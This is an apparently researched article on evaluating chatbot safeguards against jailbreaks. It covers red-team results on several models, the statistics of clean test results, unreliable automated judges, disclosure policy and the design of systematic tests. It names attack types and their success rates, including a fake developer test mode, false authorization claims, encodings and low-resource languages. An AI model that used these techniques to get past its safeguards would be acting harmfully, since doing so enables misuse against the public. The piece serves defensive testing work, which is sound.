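The results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers worked under very different conditions. FAR.AI sent fixed attacks through the ordinary interface. The institute's experts could read the reasoning of the model that monitors safety, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and the labels that the classifiers gave each message, none of which a real attacker would have. The experts could also revise an attack after every failure. Timm and colleagues excluded such adaptive attacks because of their cost, but expect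 them to work particularly well on the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its test, but The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

FAR.AI's zero is therefore fair evidence that someone with a kit of public techniques would struggle, but very weak evidence of how a patient expert would do. The institute's results probably overstate how quickly a criminal would succeed, since the inside information must have saved a good deal of time. Nobody has published a test in which the same experts attack the same system with and without that information, though such a test would be very useful.

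OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without one. With the safeguards running, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks, but it succeeded on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

The 0% applies only to that one attack. Four private red-teaming organizations also spent more than a month on the system, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The UK institute still expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Automated search is good at exploring many variations and confirming that a repair works, but so far it hasn't removed the need for people who can study a particular defense and think of a new attack.

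Other organizations have used different methods to test models released since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public competitions and reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. We can't conclude from these rates that Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found, because the measures differ too much. A rate of about 5.6% could mean that one attack in 18 always works and the rest never do, or that every attack works one time in 18. The attacker has a universal jailbreak only in the first case.

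Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces an index that combines tests of common adversarial techniques with harmless requests. The index would help show how much a model's resistance hinders its ordinary users, a question FAR.AI left open about Fable 5.

### Layers that cover for each other

FAR.AI recommends several independent safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one still faces another. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, and adding separate input and output filters that can read common encodings, structured data and text inside images, and that consider the whole conversation. They also recommend training models to rank instructions, so that a user can't switch off a developer's rule. They want developers to test combinations of techniques as well, because a system can resist each technique alone but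 fail when they are combined.

The advice fits the results, since the two strongest systems come from companies that have spent over a year building layers of this kind, but this is a correlation among four models. FAR.AI attacked finished products from outside and couldn't remove one layer at a time, so its test can't show which layers were worth adding. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for combined stacks are a reason not to assume that every added layer helps.

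OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, aiming for the two layers to fail on different attacks. It also bans or restricts accounts that keep probing, but none of these tests measured the effect of doing so. An attacker who needs a thousand attempts to find a jailbreak may lose the account long before succeeding, though a determined attacker can open others.

### A known attack on a new model

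Developers don't always need an inventive tester. Sometimes they need to rerun last year's attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe FAR.AI's May test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. It refused every harmful request that they sent directly. They then tried three kinds of attack through DeepSeek's own service:

| Type of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
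|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that imitates a developer's test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authorization | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A fake safety approval placed at the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest attack was also the most successful. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Any developer who tested each model against a file of known jailbreaks before release would have caught this.

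Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can repair its own service, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The UK institute found open models in general much easier to break, because an attacker who holds the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without filters.

### Secret jailbreaks

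The jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol are secret because criminals could use them. This makes it unclear how much people who can't see the attacks should believe about them.

OpenAI published the finding although it reflects badly on its product, and worked to reproduce the specific jailbreaks so it could block them, so there is little doubt that they existed. Outsiders can't tell from this what share of requests the jailbreaks worked on, how much they relied on inside information, or whether the repairs would stop a slightly different version. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

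An announcement by a lone researcher is much weaker evidence. A screenshot of a harmful answer, if genuine, can show that a model failed once, but a claim that a jailbreak is "universal" covers many requests and needs a count of how many succeeded. The researcher could support that claim without publishing the prompt by letting an independent body choose requests the researcher hasn't seen, watch the jailbreak run on the live product, and publish the success rate. FAR.AI took a partial step toward this by giving the affected companies an unredacted report and offering it to governments and established researchers.

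Big decisions can depend on claims the public cannot check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an "alleged" jailbreak that worked only on a narrow set of cyber requests.

They argue that researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted and sign an agreement not to publish without the company's consent, even after the company fixes the flaw. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability reporting programs they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence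 that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Non-disclosure agreements weaken the evidence from bounties. Some skilled people say they won't sign one, so a program that finds no universal jailbreak may simply have failed to attract the person who could have found it. Companies grade the submissions themselves, usually by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade them leniently. A jailbreak that affects several companies' models may be known only to the first company that receives it.

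Secrecy has a purpose, because a published jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and tell governments and other affected companies sooner. They also want companies to publish their grading rules and accept reports year-round.

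One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

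Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies and would probably gain influence under such a system, but that doesn't make the proposal less sensible. Google has a more substantive objection, that repairing jailbreaks takes long work across several disciplines, so a program built for ordinary software bugs is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google were right about repairs, it would still need to know which jailbreaks exist. Anthropic already accepts cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish once the timing is agreed.

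## What a count of failed attacks proves

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 entries. Suppose a tester sends all of them to a chatbot in various disguises and gets no harmful answers. The attack success rate is 0%, but the chatbot may still have a weakness that none of the 520 attempts exposed.

### Zero successes in 520 attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true success rate were 1%, 520 attacks would all fail only 0.5% of the time, so a tester who sees 520 failures can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, all 520 would fail 59% of the time, so the tester can't rule that rate out.

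By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the clean sheet less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper limit:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 520 attempts, this gives 0.57%, or about one attack in 174. A good approximation is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

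FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, but up to 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal. The parts in its kit allow over 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The true number of universal jailbreaks could be zero, but 1,000 failures are too few to rule out 300,000. Timm and colleagues use the same 0.3% limit to calculate a cost of "over $14,000, if one exists".

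The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If every attack in English fails, that puts no limit on how often attacks in Zulu would succeed, unless the tester has separate reason to think the chatbot treats the two languages alike.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a system. Under one, it has a worrying failure rate. Under the other, the rate is acceptable, which in Kaur's main examples means half as high. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by the likelihood ratio:

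((1 − worrying rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^*n*

If attacks succeed at a worrying rate of 1% rather than 0.5%, a run of 520 failed prompts is only 0.073 times as likely. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of the worrying rate at about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. A system with either of these lower rates would probably pass the test, so passing is weak evidence that it has the lower one.

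The table gives the number of independent prompts that must all fail to meet each of three standards.

| Worrying rate | A system this bad passes less than 5% of the time | Odds shift tenfold | Odds shift a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The evidence needed before release depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, someone who starts from even odds that the system is safe needs evidence that raises those odds to 100 to 1 before releasing it.

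Kaur assumes that no benchmark can feasibly exceed 100,000 independent prompts. Under that cap, a clean result can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%, so Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures. The cap is a practical limit that a company with automated attacks could exceed, but writing that many meaningfully different prompts is much harder. I think the advice is right for failures that would be catastrophic even once.

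Kaur also argues that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one, and gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1 for the 1% case. In 520 prompts, a tester would expect about five failures at a rate of 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. A single failure therefore also favors the acceptable rate, but less strongly than no failures would.

Skilled attackers can supply the same evidence with far fewer attempts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A strong system is then nine times as likely as a weak one to survive, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. In the 0.1% example, a tester would need about 4,400 failed prompts to shift the odds that much.

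But if the campaign also broke 85% of strong systems, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A red-teamer's failures are therefore informative only to the extent that the red-teamer breaks weak systems more often than strong ones, however high the overall success rate. These percentages are hypothetical, and measuring real ones would require running the same campaign on reference systems. A laboratory can easily make a weak system by switching off a safeguard, but it may struggle to find a strong one, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested by December 2025.

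### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, because a bad idea at the start can make all the later messages fail. Kaur counts a second trial only when someone starts over with no shared notes, and warns that counting individual messages is the easiest way to misuse the method.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Treating every attempt as independent would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.0015%, which is far too strong a conclusion. People are a better unit, and 183 of them attacked the first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one trial, up to 1.6% of similar people might have succeeded. At that rate, about five of the 339 participants in a public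 test could be expected to succeed. The 183 failures were good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but they didn't guarantee that everyone in a larger group would fail.

Prompts in a fixed test can depend on each other too, because testers often write many variants of one template. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

effective prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

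Here *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means the variants succeed or fail independently, and 1 means they all succeed or all fail. With ten variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Putting 274 into the rule of three raises the upper limit from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that the effective number is an approximation, not a true sample size. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own success rate, gives a limit of about 0.8% for the same test. Both limits are more realistic than 0.57%, but a tester can calculate them only by recording which prompts share a template.

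Similar attacks also inflate counts of successes. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak, they measured how many parts each pair of successful attacks shared. If ten equally reliable attacks each shared half their parts with every other, they would count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 distinct attacks, under this method.

### One weak cell among a hundred

Suppose a tester tries every combination of ten languages and ten encodings. In 99 of the 100 combinations, the chatbot never gives a harmful answer. In the other, perhaps Welsh in Base64, it gives one 60% of the time. The average success rate is only 0.6%, but an attacker who finds the weak combination will use it every time and succeed 60% of the time.

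If the tester spreads 520 prompts evenly, each cell gets about five. In this example, that is enough to find the problem, because there is only a 1% chance that all five attempts on the weak cell fail. But if the tester reports only the total, three successes in 520 attempts will look like noise.

Five attempts could miss a milder weakness. If attacks on the weak cell succeeded 20% of the time, all five would fail in a third of tests. With 520 failed attacks, five per cell, a tester can put an upper limit of 0.57% on the average success rate but only 45% on the rate for any particular cell.

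Lowering the limit to 5% in each cell takes 59 prompts per cell, or 5,900 in all. Each of the 100 limits still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the tester needs about 149 prompts per cell.

Testers can reduce these numbers by assuming that similar cells behave alike, so that a clean result in Spanish counts partly toward Portuguese. This is sometimes reasonable, but in Ifebi and colleagues' experiments, refusals fell sharply between two neighboring tiers of languages, so the assumption itself needs testing.

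### Attackers who keep trying

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, their strictest automated judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each one 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. Current models are much harder to break, but if a model's replies vary, a single refusal is weak evidence that it will keep refusing the same request.

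The simple formula usually exaggerates how fast the risk grows across a whole set of requests, because some are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each. If all requests were equally difficult, over 99% would succeed after 1,000. In practice, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this by letting each request have its own chance of success. Their estimate is:

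success after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − success after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The number α, fitted to the data, sets how fast the success rate grows with more attempts. If α were 0.3, a 40% success rate after 100 attempts would become about 70% after 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the formula always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a request that a system will never answer, and I wouldn't trust it far beyond the data.

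Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better may depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to a prompt's characters did worse than a more sophisticated attack on the first try, but were doing better by the fifteenth.

For a task with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after each failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which an AI agent has failed each step ten times out of ten. They ask how many attempts someone could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The test results support at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A user who saves each partial answer from a chatbot is closer to the second case. Both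 figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did when testers started it at each step, which the test can't confirm.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, every success and failure has been correctly labeled. With an imperfect judge, the expected result is:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

For FAR.AI's automated judge, with its false positive rate of 2.3% and false negative rate of 23.6%, this gives:

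| True success rate | Observed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 9% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% |

The judge overstates the attack success rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it when the true rate is higher, so strong systems look less safe than they are and weak systems look safer. At a true rate of 1%, only a quarter of the successes it reports are real. It reported two successes among the 200 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and both were false alarms.

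Cruder judges do much worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that the pattern-matching judges in most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attacks succeeded, only 3% of the successes reported by such a judge would be real. One tool reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

A judge with a 2.3% false positive rate should flag about 12 of 520 failed attacks as successes, so an honest report of zero usually means that someone checked the flagged replies by hand. Checking those replies removes the false positives but doesn't find the successes the judge missed. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, 520 attempts provide only as much evidence as about 397 would with a judge that misses none, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.57% to 0.75%.

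Testers can also run the formula backward:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

An observed attack success rate of 3% becomes 0.9% after correction. But the false positive rate is estimated from only eight errors in 354 replies, and its 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. Across that interval, the corrected success rate ranges from 2.5% to below zero, which is impossible. The correction works well when many attacks succeed, but it can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

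Repeated attempts make false positives worse, because a judge that sees 50 replies to one request has 50 chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts each, even if every reply was harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labelers found only 1,437 harmful replies among 6,642 that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The judge's mistakes especially favored attacks that took many samples. Four other judges did little better than chance on the same replies, though this test was a bit harsh because the sample left out the obvious refusals that make up most replies in an ordinary test.

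*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add back successes the judge missed, which can be the larger problem. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general-purpose language models judged 596 human-labeled replies. The best found 65% of the harmful replies and the worst found 6%. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of a harmful reply changed their verdicts 39% to 88% of the time.

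A panel of judges can reduce false alarms. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agree. However, the panel reviews only replies already flagged as successes, so it can't catch successes that the first stage missed. Judges are even less reliable in many low-resource languages, so testers probably need native speakers at both stages for those languages.

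### Comparing two success rates

If attacks succeed 10% of the time against one system and 20% of the time against another, the first may be safer, or the two tests may have measured different things. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a comparison is fair only if both figures accurately estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare.

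An older experiment on Llama 2 fails the first condition. The researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. But their attack counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request succeeded, while the rival got only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 undisguised requests, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries. A fair test gives the undisguised request as many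 tries as the jailbreak.

The number of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies per request, and a nested-story attack scored 32% with one. When each had up to five replies, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The lower limit also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

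Using the same judge on both systems isn't enough to meet the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge correctly identifies 76% of successes but counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap is entirely due to the judge's different error rates on the two systems.

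The choice of automated judge can change which model appears safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. By human labels, attacks succeeded about equally often, 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3. One judge reported 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from that model. OpenAI's moderation service reported 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 2 look safer, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A single person assigned the human labels, and the first judge's gap could be due to chance, but the types of error are clear enough.

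Judges also disagree because researchers define success differently. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require an answer that could plausibly cause harm. The choice can greatly change the results for translated requests. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a judge that searched for refusal phrases counted 96% of attacks in low-resource languages as successful, while one that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. They also read 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

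Even with identical methods, detecting small differences requires large tests. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. A new model that scores slightly better than its predecessor on a 520-prompt test may be no safer.

Large differences are much easier to trust. Directly removing a model's ability to refuse worked far better than adding machine-optimized text to the prompt according to all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, although the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. FAR.AI's ranking is also fairly secure, because the gaps were wide and every system faced the same requests, attacks and judge. The judge missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, the version in the human-labeled sample, so its errors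 are unlikely to explain the gap between those two companies. The test can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is safer, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either.

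## How to design a systematic adversarial test

If the operator who forbids bread recipes wants failed attacks to count as evidence of safety, they should first write down the claim the test will evaluate. That claim determines which attacks to run and how many must fail.

### Claim, attacker and success

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn each usage rule into a requirement for the safeguards, and to specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. For example, the rule "Users may not ask for bread recipes" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from getting bread recipes". A testable version might be that a home baker with free online tools will get a usable recipe from fewer than 5% of attempts, in any of six languages. Almost no test result could disprove a vaguer claim, such as "the chatbot is robust".

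Testers should model the attacker on someone who might plausibly attempt the misuse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires methods that match the capabilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For a biological weapon, the likely misuser might be a trained scientist with money, and a hobbyist's failed attempts would reveal very little about what that scientist could do.

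The tester should also define success before seeing any replies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply from 0 to 2 on "legitimization", whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on "enablement", whether it gives information that would help someone do it. For most hazards, a 2 on either score counts as a violation, so a reply that endorses baking but contains no recipe could count. An operator who worries only about recipes should use enablement alone. The scores depend on what a reply means once decoded, so a recipe in Base64 counts the same as one in plain text.

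### Dimensions and layers

The experiments with encodings, translations and stories suggest varying the harm, the language, the text form, the framing and the number of turns. Suppose the operator chooses six languages, five text forms and four framings. Starting from a plain, direct request in English and varying one of these at a time would test only 13 of the 120 combinations.

The effects of attack type and language don't simply add up. Atil and colleagues' logic attack, for example, made three open models less safe in English but safer in Telugu.

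The tester should run the attacks on each layer alone to find where repairs are needed, and then on the full system to see how the layers behave together. For each attack that fails on the full system, the tester should record whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, or the model misunderstood it.

One model can also appear in several products with different safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, therefore recommends reporting a separate result for each major deployment.

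### Four controls

A chatbot can resist every attack for reasons unrelated to good safeguards. Each control in this table tests for one of these reasons.

| Control | What the tester sends | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | Questions about soup, in the same languages, encodings and stories | The chatbot refuses anything unusual |
| Comprehension check | Questions with known answers, in the same forms | The model can't read the prompts |
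| Weak model | The same attacks, sent to a model with few or no safeguards | The attacks don't work on anything, or the judge misses successes |
| Held-out attack family | A type of attack that the safeguards' developers never used | The safeguards stop only familiar attacks |

Without the first two controls, a test can record fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests, as the MLCommons benchmark did for three of eight open models. The benchmark's main measure is the "resilience gap", the percentage of safe replies to plain requests minus the percentage of safe replies to jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues found an average gap of 7.57 points across the eight models, but the gap was negative for those three.

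These models may have failed to understand the disguised prompts, or they may have recognized the style of a jailbreak and refused. The judge may also have failed to decode harmful replies. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results. Testing harmless prompts in the same disguises would have helped, and the team may add such a test later.

One of the three models was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI had broken with a public jailbreak, so a negative gap is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

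The comprehension check also affects how many attacks the tester needs. If a model can read only 70% of prompts in some cipher, only about 41 of 59 failed attacks will have been readable. The tester would need about 85 attacks to get 59 readable ones.

The best weak model is the target itself with its refusals and filters removed, because it understands the same prompts. Outside testers usually need the developer's help to get one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), under the EU code external evaluators should receive the model versions with the fewest safety measures. A tester without such access can use an unrelated open model, but that model's answers can't show that the target could have answered too.

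An attack can also fail because rewriting has removed the harm. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, had a person compare rewritten test items with the originals, without knowing how each had been changed. The person judged that 83% still tested the same harm. At that rate, only about 49 of 59 attacks would still test the intended harm, so someone should check a sample of the rewritten attacks before the test begins.

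A held-out family of attacks has to differ in kind from the attacks used in development. If the developers trained a filter on pirate stories, an unfamiliar cipher is a better test of whether it can handle new attacks than a detective story is. A family is no longer held out once the developers use its results to make repairs, so the tester needs a supply of new families.

### Who attacks, and for how long

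Software should run the broad search, since it can send thousands of prompts and log every reply. Native speakers should check the translations and write some requests themselves, because a garbled translation can make a model look safe. Experts should test a few combinations in depth and revise each attempt after reading the reply, since a system such as GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones.

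The results depend heavily on effort, so each group needs a stated budget of time, queries and money. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 published attacks the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that uses a second model to search for better wording succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes. Within 100 calls, the random attack succeeded on 96% of requests and the search attack on 91.5%.

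He and colleagues recommend measuring an attacker's effort mainly in calls to the target model, because anyone can count them and too many can get the attacker's account banned. But these calls don't capture all of the effort. The attack that needed the fewest, about four per request, relied on a lot of rewriting by the attacker's own model. A test report should therefore list calls to both models.

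### Counting computation

For open models, a tester can also measure how much computation an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea from cryptography, where researchers judge a lock by the work needed to break it. They estimate the cost of each pass through a model as

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations performed by the target, the judge and any model that writes attacks. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. For an attack that uses the target's internal gradients, the total also includes calculating those gradients and trying 128 candidate changes at each step.

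They tested ten small open models with up to ten steps per request, and calculated the average computation used per request by the time half the requests had succeeded. The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for four stages in the training of Tülu 3 8B.

| Training stage | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by a second model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
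| After training on example answers | 52.4 | Never reached half | Never reached half |
| After training on preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The final version took about half as much computation to break with templates as the version two stages earlier. A developer who tested only the earlier version would have overestimated how hard the final version was to break.

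Extra safety training also had mixed effects. On Qwen3 4B, it raised the compute needed for the rewriting attack from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, but the gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%. Within a single model, the compute needed differed by up to about five times between types of harm. An average over harms and attacks can therefore hide the combination that needs the least compute, which is the one an attacker would look for.

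The measure has problems even for open models. It counts the judge's computation, although an attacker can often just read the reply. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the template attack took 8.2 trillion operations. Ten average replies from that model would take at most about 3 trillion, so most of the total must have come from judging. Larger models also use more computation per reply, so the computation needed to break them can rise even if their safeguards are no better.

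Outsiders don't know how many parameters closed models have, so He and colleagues argue that computation can't be the only basis for comparison. Queries, hours and dollars are more practical measures for these models.

### Checking the judge

The tester should check the judge's accuracy on replies from the test itself, in every language and text form. If a strong system gives almost no harmful replies, there are too few to measure how often the judge misses one. The weak model can supply more harmful replies for this check.

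The MLCommons benchmark shows why the choice of labeled sample matters. On 859 replies that people had labeled, its judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of replies in any test. Yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% unsafe replies under attack, so the judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the full test than in the labeled sample. The sample's error rates therefore can't be used to correct the published results. The labeled replies were probably harder to judge, since they came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, and may have included a smaller share of plain refusals.

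More than one person should label each reply, at least in a sample. Nine people labeled the first 40 MLCommons replies, and their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. One person labeled nearly all the rest. The tester also needs a rule for when the judge model refuses to score a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to score 12 replies in Emmerson and colleagues' sample, and a program that treated a missing score as "safe" would have hidden those refusals.

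### A plan with 120 cells

The operator's 120 combinations might be:

- **Languages:** English, Spanish, Turkish, Hindi, Swahili and Welsh
- **Text forms:** plain text, Base64, a letter-substitution cipher, look-alike characters and invisible characters between letters
- **Framings:** a direct request, a story, a role and a professional pretext

To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate in one cell is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 independent attempts with no successes, or 7,080 for the whole grid. A limit of 1% takes 299 attempts per cell, or 35,880 in total. If one attempt in a cell succeeds, the 5% limit takes 93 attempts, and the tester should decide in advance whether to allow for one success.

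To be 95% confident that the jailbreak success rate is at most 5% in all 120 cells, the tester needs 152 attempts per cell, or 18,240 in total, with no successful jailbreaks.

Software can create the encoded versions, so the human work grows more slowly than the number of attempts. The 5% plan needs 59 different bread requests, each written in four framings and six languages, for a total of 1,416 texts. Native speakers would check the 1,180 that aren't in English. If each speaker can check 20 an hour, this would take 59 hours in total across the five languages. The 1% plan would take 299 hours.

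Using the same 59 requests in every cell makes comparisons between cells fairer, but a poor choice of requests would affect every result. The tester also needs many different stories, since variants of one story aren't independent attempts.

The operator can save attempts by testing in stages:

1. Make 10 attempts in every cell, 1,200 in total. Any success goes to the developers for repair.
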